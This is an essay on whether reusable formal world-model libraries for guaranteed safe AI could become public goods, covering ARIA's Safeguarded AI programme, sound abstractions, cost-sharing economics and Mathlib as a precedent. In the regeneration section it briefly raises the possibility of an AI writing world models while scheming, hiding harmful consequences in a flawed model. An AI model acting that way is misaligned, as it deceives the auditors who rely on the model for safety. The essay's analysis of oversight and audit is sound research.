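# Reusable formal world-model libraries as a public good for AI safety

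## What a formal world model is and what makes a library a public good

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, which engineers use to predict what an AI's actions would do. A world model of a power grid, for example, gives the voltages and line loads that follow when a controller brings a generator on or takes it off. The model is formal if its language has an exact meaning, so that a computer can check proofs about it. Some researchers want such proofs before anyone gives an AI control of a grid, a chemical plant or a freight network. Building the models for these proofs would take a lot of expert time, which a formal library could reduce. A formal library is a maintained collection of formal definitions and proved results that later work can import.

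Nobody yet knows whether models for infrastructure would accumulate into such libraries, or whether the libraries would help with harder domains, such as epidemics, biosecurity and economies, where the science is unsettled or outcomes depend on human or adversarial behaviour. Success requires that the models be mathematically reusable and that their owners let other people use them, two conditions that are easy to confuse.

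### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) coined the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a mathematical statement, in the terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. It produces a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or, at its weakest, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. Under their definition, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of including too much.

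An engineer can prove some things about a controller without a world model. Suppose an AI sets the inlet valve of a water tank. "The valve never opens beyond 80%" relates the AI's inputs to its outputs, and an engineer can check it from the program alone. "The tank never overflows" relates the inputs to an outcome, which depends on the tank's size, how fast water leaves it and how the level responds to the valve. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish these as input-output and input-outcome specifications. Dalrymple (2024) also argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that a specification over inputs and outputs can capture robustness to adversarial inputs, but no physical kind of safety.

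Formally, let $S$ be the set of states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ its possible observations. The AI is a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because modellers often know the range of possibilities without knowing the odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. The system meets the definition when the result lies in a permissible range.

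Since $m$ is an input to that calculation, the guarantee holds only relative to $m$. A proof about the model does not establish its validity, which is whether its definitions and assumptions fit the real system. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a controller that acts once a minute, even an error probability of one in a million per step lowers this bound to about 59% over a year. The bound is pessimistic, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the model must still be very good for the bound to be useful.

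One objection is that the world is too complex to model this well. The paper replies that a model can represent its own uncertainty, that every safety strategy rests on assumptions which a model merely makes explicit, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. The last reply is not enough to justify a library, because a second team can't use an accurate model inside a neural network unless people can extract, read and check it.

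### Levels of world model

World models differ a great deal in how far anyone can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
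- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, after a full audit by human experts.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

One system can mix levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. Roughly levels 3 and 4 are useful for a shared library. A black-box model may predict well, but users can only run it and cannot see its equations, so they have nothing to import into a proof.

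Level 4 requires a "sound abstraction". An abstraction is a coarse model that stands in for a detailed one, the way a single number for the water level stands in for the position of every molecule in a tank. It is sound if, whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another in one step, the coarse model can move from the coarse description of the first state to the coarse description of the second. A sound model may allow events that never happen, but it includes every event that can. Safety proofs therefore carry over to the detailed system, so if no run of the coarse model overflows, no run of the detailed one does either. A tank model that tracks only the average level is unsound if waves can spill over the rim while the average stays below it.

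On a strict reading, very few models reach level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous by their own definition, since engineers seldom derive such models from fundamental physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a less demanding approach, in which agents learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that can be formally analysed. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error. Knowing the size of the error gives less assurance than knowing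 that the model leaves nothing out, but it might be enough where nobody has written down the relevant laws.

### One water tank, described three ways

Engineers use the word "model" loosely, and many of the "models" that infrastructure companies own would not support a proof. A water tank with an inflow, an outflow and an overflow limit is enough to show how a formal model, a simulation model and a data format differ.

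In the formal model, $L$ is the water level. The inflow raises it at rate $in$ and the outflow lowers it at rate $out$, so $L' = in - out$. The safety specification is $L \le L_o$, where $L_o$ is the overflow level. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) uses this tank and adds an alarm level that separates two modes of operation. Computer scientists call such a system hybrid because the water level changes continuously while the controller makes discrete decisions.

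Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, give the controller a rule that keeps the tank safe. Write $T$ for the longest time between two decisions. At each decision the controller may pick any net flow $f$ (inflow minus outflow) as long as

$$f \le \frac{L_o - L}{T}.$$

With the limit at 5 metres, the water at 4 metres and a decision every ten minutes, the level may rise by at most 10 centimetres a minute. The proof starts from a level $L$ within the limit. After $t$ minutes, with $t \le T$, the level is $L + ft$. If $f$ is negative, the level has fallen. If $f$ is positive, the level is at most $L + fT$, which by the rule is at most $L_o$. The controller then decides again from a level within the limit, and the argument repeats. The proof therefore covers every run of the model, of any length and with any permitted choice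 of flows. It assumes that the level reading is right, the valve delivers the flow that the controller chose, and the next decision comes on time. If the valve sticks, the water could overflow even though the proof is valid.

A simulation model computes one case at a time. U.S. EPA's *EPANET 2.2 User Manual* describes a widely known simulator for water distribution systems. The user supplies the pipes, pumps, tanks and demands, and the program calculates how the tank levels change over the chosen period. A thousand runs without an overflow are evidence about those thousand cases, but another combination of demand and pump failure could still cause one. A modelling convenience can also determine the result of a safety test in advance. DHI, a water-engineering organisation whose MIKE+ software can use EPANET as its engine, documents a setting named "Can overflow". When the setting is on, inflow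 to a full tank spills. When it is off, the program temporarily closes any link that would send more water in, so the simulated tank cannot overflow however badly an AI runs the pumps, and every controller would pass an overflow test. Turning the setting off is harmless when planning a network but would invalidate a safety case, and only someone who knew about the setting would think to check it.

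A data format specifies how to record facts about a tank. In an EPANET input file, each tank takes one line, with a label, the bottom elevation, the initial, minimum and maximum levels, the diameter, the minimum volume and, optionally, a volume curve and a YES or NO for overflow. The line doesn't specify how the level changes with time, so two programs can read it correctly and compute different levels. Formats are still valuable because they let one company's software read another company's data, and the electricity industry has built elaborate ones for its grids. But a proof also requires the equations for how the level changes.

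### Four layers of a model

The tank also shows what someone might reuse. In *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL*, Foster, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2021) verified a version of it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The water level has to stay between a lower and an upper bound. A controller measures the level and switches the pump on when the water comes within one unit of the lower bound and off when it comes within one unit of the upper. Their work has four layers, as do most models of infrastructure.

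| Layer | What it holds | In the tank proof |
|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | Results that belong to no particular application | The theory of differential equations, including a theorem on when an equation has exactly one solution |
| Component laws | How one kind of part behaves | The level rises at inflow minus outflow with the pump on, and falls at the outflow rate with it off |
| System models | Components joined together | Tank, pump and controller, repeating in a loop |
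| Site data | The values for one real installation | The two bounds and the two flow rates |

Foster and colleagues leave the site data as symbols. Their theorem assumes only that the outflow rate is positive and that the inflow rate exceeds it, so it holds for any tank of this design that meets those conditions. A second operator could import the upper three layers and supply four numbers. In the model, the water runs only until it could reach a bound, and the controller must have measured again by then. To know whether the model is valid for her site, she would have to check that her equipment is that fast.

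Other changes affect higher layers. A second pump alters the system model. If the water drains through a hole in the bottom, the outflow depends on the depth, so the component law has to change as well. Neither change affects the theory of differential equations. The same paper provides a small piece of evidence that this general layer is reusable. Foster and colleagues also verify properties of a pendulum and an autonomous boat with the same general mathematics and proof methods, but the tank's law doesn't help with the boat.

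The components of a system model may come from different modelling traditions, and without a common foundation, two formally correct component libraries might not fit together. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, lists differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, probabilistic graphical models and hybrid automata, and argues that committing to any one of them would limit the applications too early. The programme is therefore funding a common foundation in which people could express and combine models from all of them. Modelica, a language for simulation models, had a similar goal in engineering decades earlier.

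Site data is an important part of a world model. Dalrymple hoped that AI systems would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings and use them to fill in models, which suggests that this work now takes a lot of labour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

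### Public goods, club goods and commons

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A public good, such as basic scientific research, is neither rival nor readily excludable. A club good, such as a subscription database, is non-rival but excludable. A commons, in the strict sense of a common-pool resource, is rival but hard to keep people from using, like a fishery in which each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest.

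In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) says that technology alone determines whether a good is rival, while technology and law together determine whether it is excludable. His non-rival goods include mathematical results and software, which can outlive their makers and serve any number of users at once. He also uses software as an example of exclusion, since an owner can restrict access to program code through encryption or a law against copying. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) makes the point more generally, drawing on the work of Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In their view, excludability comes in degrees and depends on the technology and institutions of the day, so a good can move from one category to another.

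A formal library is non-rival, since a thousand engineers can import the tank theorem without leaving less of it for the next one. Whether that engineer may import it depends on decisions about licences, secrecy and encryption. The same files can be a public good under an open licence and a club good behind a paywall. Access can also differ between layers of the library. The law of a filling tank is in the textbooks, but the operator of a particular waterworks may keep its dimensions and pump rates private.

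Owners can have good reasons to exclude others. In Romer's account, creating a design is costly and copying it costs next to nothing, so a firm that sold copies at the cost of copying would never recover the cost of the design. Either the firm keeps some power to exclude, or someone else, typically a government, pays. ARIA is a government funder, but its programme has not always planned to make its work open. Dalrymple's 2024 plan put the machine-learning work, including AI tools for writing world models, in a single secure UK institution, where much of the research would stay private by default. Ammann's revision moved the £18 million for that work into tooling, which is open-source or permissively licensed by default, though applications may have proprietary or sensitive parts.

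Ammann also asks how to sustain an "open-source commons" after the programme's funding ends in 2027, including its maintenance, documentation, standards and governance. The files are not a commons in the strict sense, because nobody can use them up. The time of the people who review and repair them is closer to one, because an hour spent on one contribution is unavailable to other contributors, and an open project cannot easily turn away people who ask for that time.

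## Four views on whether shared libraries of world models will form

There are four views on whether shared libraries will form, which differ on what would happen if, for example, an electricity company paid for a formal model of its grid. The next company might import most of that model (accumulation) or find that little of it fits (locality). The owner might refuse to share it (private provision), or AI might write new models so easily that nobody asks for it (regeneration). People who work on guaranteed safe AI, and their critics, have argued for parts of accumulation and locality. The cases for private provision and regeneration are reconstructed from scattered remarks, and neither view has a named proponent.

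### Accumulation

The argument begins with infrastructure operators, who could afford the first models and have a lot to gain from better control. Dalrymple's original thesis for the ARIA programme aimed at a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Grid balancing and supply chains were among the candidates. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, puts the balancing costs of Britain's National Grid at more than £3 billion a year. Saving 1% of that would free £30 million a year, about half the ARIA programme's total budget of £59 million. Grids and warehouses also meet one of Dalrymple's conditions for an early application, that the science be largely settled, so modellers could spend their time writing it down.

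The next premise is that later teams can reuse parts of what the first teams wrote. Dalrymple planned a common modelling language and a version-controlled store for world models and specifications. AI systems would propose changes, and people would review every one, as programmers review code. Dalrymple also wanted models from different fields to fit together, and gave the example of a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on the power grid.

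For example, one team might have an epidemic model in which a lockdown is a possible action, and another might have a grid model that takes hourly demand as an input. If both teams used the same language, someone could work out what a lockdown does to the grid by writing only the link between the models, which states how much demand moves from offices to homes and at what hours. An infrastructure model would then be useful in a harder domain, but it would not make the epidemic model easier to write.

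The last premise is that reuse spreads the cost. Developers have a reason to skip any safety measure that costs money. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on thorough testing would presumably have to pay for the tests again with each new AI system. With some forms of guaranteed safe AI, most of the cost would come only once. After people have settled on a safety specification and developed verification methods that scale, they could check each new system against it at a much lower marginal cost. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) makes the same argument and adds the world model to the things developers could reuse.

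Both versions are about new AI systems. If a grid operator replaced its AI controller every year for ten years, it could use one world model ten times (with updates), and the model's cost per controller would fall by almost 90%. That is a good reason for the operator to buy a model, but it doesn't produce a shared library. A shared library would also require that a second operator could import much of the model, and that people modeling something other than grids could import some of it. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this when they suggest using approximate models as modules of one another, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and a molecule as made of atoms. But they suggest it to reduce computation, and don't estimate how much a second user would save.

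The full accumulation view is therefore also partly a reconstruction. Ammann's revised programme thesis of 2026 comes closest to stating it. In it, Ammann hopes that formal modelling will become cheaper and "more reusable" across a widening set of domains, and that other people will build the most important applications after the programme ends.

### Why four firms might not build a £6 million library

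Even if reuse saves money overall, the library may not get funded. In an invented example, a library of component laws and system models costs £6 million to write. Each application costs £1.5 million to model without the library and £0.5 million with it, so the library saves £1 million per application. Four firms have three applications each.

Without the library, the four firms spend £18 million on their twelve applications. With it, they spend £6 million on the applications and £6 million on the library. The library saves £12 million in modelling costs, twice what it costs to build, so it is clearly worth building. But each firm saves only £3 million on its own three applications, so a firm that built the library alone would lose £3 million.

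| Firms that share the cost | Each pays | Each saves | Result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £6m | £3m | loses £3m |
| 2 | £3m | £3m | breaks even |
| 3 | £2m | £3m | gains £1m |
| 4 | £1.5m | £3m | gains £1.5m |

The four firms could share the bill, but if the library will be open to everyone, each firm gains more by letting the other three pay. It then gains the full £3 million, while the others still gain £1 million each after paying their shares. All four firms can work this out, so each waits for the others and nobody builds the library.

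More generally, let $F$ be the cost of the library, $s$ the saving per application, $n$ the total number of applications and $k$ the number that the largest firm has. The library is worth building if $ns > F$, but no firm will build it alone unless $ks > F$. Here $ns$ is £12 million and $ks$ is £3 million, so a library that costs between £3 million and £12 million is worth building but unprofitable for any user to build alone. A national grid operator with seven applications would build this library without help. If the applications are spread over many small users, someone has to organise the users, or a government has to pay for the library.

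The result depends heavily on $s$. The other three views can be read as claims about why $s$ might be small or who could collect it.

### Locality

The locality view is that models are specific to their sites, depend on measurement and go out of date, so a second user saves little by importing one. The best arguments for it come from critics of guaranteed safe AI, but they were debating whether strong guarantees are possible at all, so applying their arguments to libraries is an inference.

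Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, starts by distinguishing proofs about symbols from proofs about the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The check ruled out certain design errors but did not prove that the rover would land. Proving something about the landing would have required a precise model of the physical process and accurate data about its starting state. Dickson argues that getting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. In biology, the task can be overwhelming. Google's researchers took years to map one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

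If Dickson is right about which parts of a model cost the most, a library would hold the cheap layers and each user would still pay for the expensive one. General mathematics and component laws are easy to share, but a utility can't get measurements of its own transformers from another utility. Dickson adds that anyone using an imported proof must establish that the installed machine matches the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no defects or hidden back doors. That requires a physical inspection at each site.

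Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the comments that every branch of engineering already has formal models of its field, with design rules and experiments that connect them to fundamental physics, and that many branches were starting to put their models into proof assistants such as Lean. Another commenter objected that engineers' approximations are "quite local and application-specific". Engineers simplify one way for optical fibre and another for friction, the commenter said, and they often fit a model to measurements instead of deriving it from deeper physics, which usually gives smaller errors. Where they have no good model, they overbuild. The commenter added that someone who knew all of quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. A third participant answered that physicists generally know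 what each approximation leaves out and can check it with a more exact calculation if needed.

This disagreement is less of a problem for a library than it looks. A library can include one law for optical fibre and another for friction, as long as each states the conditions under which it applies. Thousands of engineers work with optical fibre, so a law that applies only there could still save them a lot of work. But a library can't usefully include a model that someone fitted to the measurements of a single installation. The important question is therefore how much of a typical infrastructure model is fitted this way, and neither side in the comments gave a figure.

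Models also go out of date, and the best examples come from advocates of guaranteed safe AI. One possible power-grid application that Dalrymple listed is keeping network models up to date as households install rooftop solar panels. Dalrymple and colleagues describe human drivers who grow used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, which could invalidate a safety assessment that relied on their earlier behaviour. They expect the use of powerful AI to create new situations of this sort. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple describes the products of the ARIA programme as "tailor-made for specific settings", such as a particular power grid.

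Ammann replies to Dickson that a model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 on a temperature without specifying the temperature itself. The proof covers every state the model allows, so it doesn't require complete data on the starting state. Ammann doesn't apply this argument to libraries, but it extends naturally to them. A loose enough bound can hold at many installations whose exact temperatures differ, so conservative component models could be reused across sites where exact ones could not.

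Looser bounds give weaker guarantees, however. A model that allowed any temperature would fit every site but rule out no accidents. One commenter on Ammann's essay called it "risible" to claim that sound models can avoid being too loose to prove anything useful. That seems too pessimistic for simple equipment, since the water-tank theorem of Foster and colleagues already covers a family of tanks. It is much less certain whether the same approach works for a national grid, where many loose bounds add up.

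Ammann also argues that modellers can often ignore microscopic detail, and cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that researchers trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. This is evidence that a simple abstraction can work, but it is weaker evidence for reuse, because the researchers fitted their simulation to data from one table-tennis arena and the springs have no certified error bound. To deal with the missing bound, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. The monitor also gives some protection against an outdated model, though someone still has to repair the model.

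The two sides are furthest apart on biology. Dickson holds that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the body over years, and notes that in 2022 a leading group could simulate one minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. Ammann proposes a narrower test to guarantee that a virus cannot infect a human, which would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. This test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would require simulating only a tiny patch of membrane rather than a whole body.

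If this worked, the human half of the comparison would suit a shared library well, because everyone screening a virus would need the same list of membrane proteins. But the modelling is far off. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* Ammann was also answering, compared proposals for formal guarantees in biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

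Ammann accepts part of the locality view. The approach suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, much better than problems that depend on what individual people do. Single applications may be narrow, but Ammann expects the workflow that produces them to be general. A shared workflow would save teams work on tools, but each team could still use the same software to write its own model from scratch.

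In the invented example, locality means a smaller $s$. If the library cut the cost of an application only from £1.5 million to £1.2 million, twelve applications would save £3.6 million in total, less than the £6 million cost of the library. The library would not be worth building, and a government grant would only move the loss to taxpayers.

### Private provision

Someone who favours private provision can accept that models are reusable and still doubt that they will be public goods. The argument, as reconstructed here, starts from Romer's point that designs are costly to produce but cheap to copy, so investors will pay for a formal model only if they can charge its users. Operators of critical systems also want a supplier who will install the model, support it and take responsibility for its faults, which volunteers seldom do. Investors therefore fund proprietary models and operators use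 them in real control rooms, while developers of open models wait for grants.

Parts of this view appear in ARIA's plans. Dalrymple's thesis let teams keep their application models and libraries proprietary, and Ammann's revision says that commercialisation may drive adoption, attract further investment and help put verified work into operational use. Neither concludes that the shared layers should also be proprietary.

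The invented library shows why the argument is attractive. A vendor could spend £6 million on it and charge £0.75 million per application. Each application would then cost a firm £1.25 million in total, £0.25 million less than before. The vendor would take in £9 million and make a £3 million profit. The four firms wouldn't have to agree on anything, and none of them could use the library without paying.

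The price would exclude some users. For example, a public health agency that wants to study how blackouts affect hospitals might save £0.4 million by using the library. It would not pay £0.75 million for access, even though serving it would cost the vendor almost nothing. The vendor might offer a discount, but it would have to know that the agency exists and what the library is worth to the agency. Uses in harder domains are likely to be excluded in the same way, because they come later, have less funding and are hard to predict when the vendor sets its terms.

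The start-up HASH, which leads an ARIA project on pharmaceutical supply chains, gives a small indication of what firms will do. According to ARIA's programme page, HASH has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and it is working with industrial partners to test and scale its products. The company was evidently willing to collect reusable models as a step towards selling something. But public money supported the work, so it is weak evidence of whether a firm would have built the library unaided.

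Private vendors can accumulate a lot of models. A vendor with fifty customers might have the best grid library in the world and reuse it every week. The private-provision and accumulation views differ on who else may import the files, and on what terms.

### Regeneration

According to the regeneration view, which is also a reconstruction, AI will write models on demand, so a stored library will matter less. The view builds on a method that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, in which large language models write probabilistic programs that describe a system. This moves most of the labour from people to machines and can produce a model that people can read. Dalrymple's thesis adds AI that extracts mathematical models from scientific papers or conjectures them from data. If such tools become good and cheap, an operator could order a model of its site as it is that day. That would remove two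 of the problems that locality raises, because a fresh model fits the site and hasn't had time to go out of date. It would also weaken the vendor's position, since few people would pay £0.75 million for something they could generate for less.

Dickson doubted that AI help with modelling would come in time. People have already put something like millions of expert hours into physics, biological modelling and the other sciences involved, so an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. Dickson concluded that major help would arrive with superintelligence, if at all. Evidence since then has favoured the optimists, at least on the pace of AI in general. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. AI has also become very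 good at writing proofs, although checking a proof does not show whether the world model it relies on is valid.

The last point is the main difficulty for regeneration. Dalrymple's thesis requires teams of people to audit the world model, because every guarantee rests on it. In the reply to the critics, Ammann rejects fully automated modelling for a similar reason. An AI could make an honest mistake, or it could be scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, and a flawed world model could easily hide the consequences. In the revised thesis, Ammann expects this to become more important as AI takes over the proofs, because trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. An operator who orders a new model every morning would need a new audit each time, so parts that experts have already examined would be worth storing even if writing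 new ones took no effort.

Cheap AI also makes libraries cheaper. If AI cut every figure in the invented example to a tenth, the library would cost £0.6 million, and each application would cost £150,000 without it or £50,000 with it. The library would still pay for itself after six applications. Regeneration is the cheaper option only if AI reduces the cost of a fresh model by much more than it reduces the cost of reusing an old one. If a fresh model fell to £0.6 million, for example, while an application built on the library stayed at £0.5 million because most of that pays for measurement at the site, the library would save only £1.2 million over the twelve applications. It would be worth writing only if it cost less than that. If human audit is the larger expense, the library is the cheaper option, because an audited library spares each new user most of that expense.

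### What became of ARIA's infrastructure-first plan

In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK would work on quantitative safety guarantees in the applications area of ARIA's programme. The teams would study users' needs and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's own tools were ready, and a second, larger phase would follow. In June 2025 Dalrymple was still planning a secure facility that would turn frontier AI into verified applications for settings such as electrical grids, and called the facility the central output of the research.

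By the end of November ARIA had dropped the competition to run the machine-learning work. Dalrymple said in the interview that the programme would probably have selected none of the applicants, because frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary skills soon "by default". When a colleague asked whether they could simply stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed. ARIA put its effort into a broader toolkit for software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems as well as the control of physical equipment. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

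In 2026 ARIA cancelled its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified security software, and ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects. According to its funding page, ARIA now accepts further proposals on a rolling basis for work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

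ARIA gave several reasons. Its original applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot, assuming developers might keep the most dangerous systems closed. ARIA judged that progress in AI had proved that assumption wrong. Ammann added in the revised thesis that timely international agreement to use AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple had come to expect AI to change society sooner and wanted results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. AI was also creating a direct threat by making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people.

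ARIA ended the plan before it had paid for a test of whether infrastructure models accumulate, so none of these reasons is a finding that they failed to. Such a test would require one team to finish a model, another to import it, and someone to record how much work the second team saved. The original theory of change didn't depend on the result. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to adopt verified safeguards, and a handful of excellent models could have done this even if they had nothing in common. ARIA has meanwhile put more money into shared languages and tools, and Ammann intends to return to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature, possibly with another call in 2027.

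The pivot counts a little against the premise that infrastructure will pay for the first models. A funder with £59 million decided that grids and supply chains would give results too slowly, and a private investor might decide the same. Dalrymple's confidence that AI would acquire the skills anyway also fits regeneration better than accumulation. But Dalrymple was referring to the skills for the whole workflow, and responded by building more shared tools, which suggests Dalrymple doesn't expect AI to make sharing pointless.

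### The cruxes

The four views divide on matters of fact, most of which people can investigate without waiting for a finished safety system:

- How much of the cost of a model is in parts that a stranger could import? In the invented example, with twelve applications, the library is worth building only if it saves more than £0.5 million on each. Accumulation requires a large saving, and locality predicts a small one because the expense is in site data and in checking that the model fits.
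- Can a component model be loose enough to hold at many sites and still tight enough to prove something useful at each of them?
- How quickly do models go out of date, and will anyone pay to keep a shared one correct when each user could leave the repairs to the others?
- Do the people who write infrastructure models need exclusive rights to recover their costs? If they do, do those rights also prevent outsiders from reading the equations and building on them?
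- Will AI reduce the cost of a new, audited model faster than it reduces the cost of reusing an old one? The price of human review probably matters more here than the price of writing.
- Does a good library for grids, chemical plants or freight make it any cheaper to model an epidemic or an economy, or does it only supply something for those models to connect to?

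## How Mathlib grew and what reuse costs

Mathlib, a library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, is the best precedent for the accumulation view because strangers use it to import large parts of one another's formal work. Mathematics is an easy case, since nobody owns theorems and they stay true. Reuse will probably take more work for models of power grids and chemical plants.

### How one proof uses another

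Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a file, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. For example, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, so nobody can create a particle in Lean without supplying that proof. The paper then defines the particle's kinetic energy as $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ and proves that it is never negative.

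The proof takes only a few lines because other people have already proved the facts it relies on, that the square of a real number is never negative and that multiplying non-negative numbers never gives a negative one. Both facts are in Mathlib, along with the definition of the real numbers, and one line at the top of a Lean file imports them. Lean checks that each imported theorem's conditions hold in the new setting. Here the condition on the mass holds because it is part of the definition of a particle. Another file can import the energy theorem in the same way, and its author doesn't have to repeat the proof or even read it.

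However, the theorem applies only to particles defined this way. If a second team defines a particle by its mass and momentum, it can't use the theorem until someone proves how the two definitions correspond. That proof is easy for one particle. But if a library had five definitions of a network and thousands of theorems about each, many users would find it quicker to start again. Krippendorf and colleagues conclude that formalising a result does not automatically make it reusable, and that reuse takes deliberate design, documentation, review and maintenance.

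### Growth since 2017

Mathlib split from Lean's core library in 2017. By 2025 it had 1.9 million lines of code, according to *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), a paper by people who work on the library. One of them, Rothgang, counted 116,000 definitions, 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors in October 2025 (*Growing mathlib*, slides). On 24 September 2026 the project's statistics page listed 137,019 definitions, 289,120 theorems and 772 contributors (Krippendorf and colleagues). The library had gained about 59,000 theorems in just over eleven months, roughly twice its yearly average over the first eight years.

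*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps which parts of the library use which others, giving more direct evidence of reuse than size alone. Its snapshot of 2 February 2026 has 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and 8.4 million links between them. Only 9.6% of the links connect declarations in the same file, and 50.9% connect declarations in different namespaces, the named areas into which contributors sort their work.

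These figures overstate deliberate reuse. Lean inserts 74.2% of the links automatically, and one of the most heavily used declarations, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself. But about 2.2 million links, or seven per declaration, are visible in the source code.

Projects outside the library are more direct evidence. Baanen and colleagues list several recent research results formalised on top of Mathlib, and an industrial project, SampCert, that used it to verify software for differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics without exposing individuals). They also call Mathlib crucial to Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then built partly on Buzzard's project when it released a complete formal proof of the theorem in September 2026. Strangers thus reused work that itself reused the library, as the accumulation view predicts. But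 these examples don't measure how much work the library saved, so a funder can't use them to estimate the saving per application.

### What makes the parts fit together

Rothgang explains that Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other. Contributors share one set of definitions, and a change in one area has to work with all the others before it is merged.

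They also try to state theorems generally. Take the rule that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. It is better to prove this once for every "ordered commutative monoid", which is any collection of things with an addition-like operation and an ordering that respects it. The rule then applies to whole numbers, fractions, real numbers and anything similar that someone defines later, without a separate proof of the rule for each.

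Choosing the right general definitions is difficult, and Mathlib's contributors keep changing them. For years the library had one definition for an ordered commutative monoid and separate ones for variants with a stricter ordering, with subtraction, or with both. Because each combination can need its own definition, ten kinds of algebra and four kinds of ordering could require forty. To confirm that something was a commutative monoid, Lean searched through the ordered structures as well as the plain ones.

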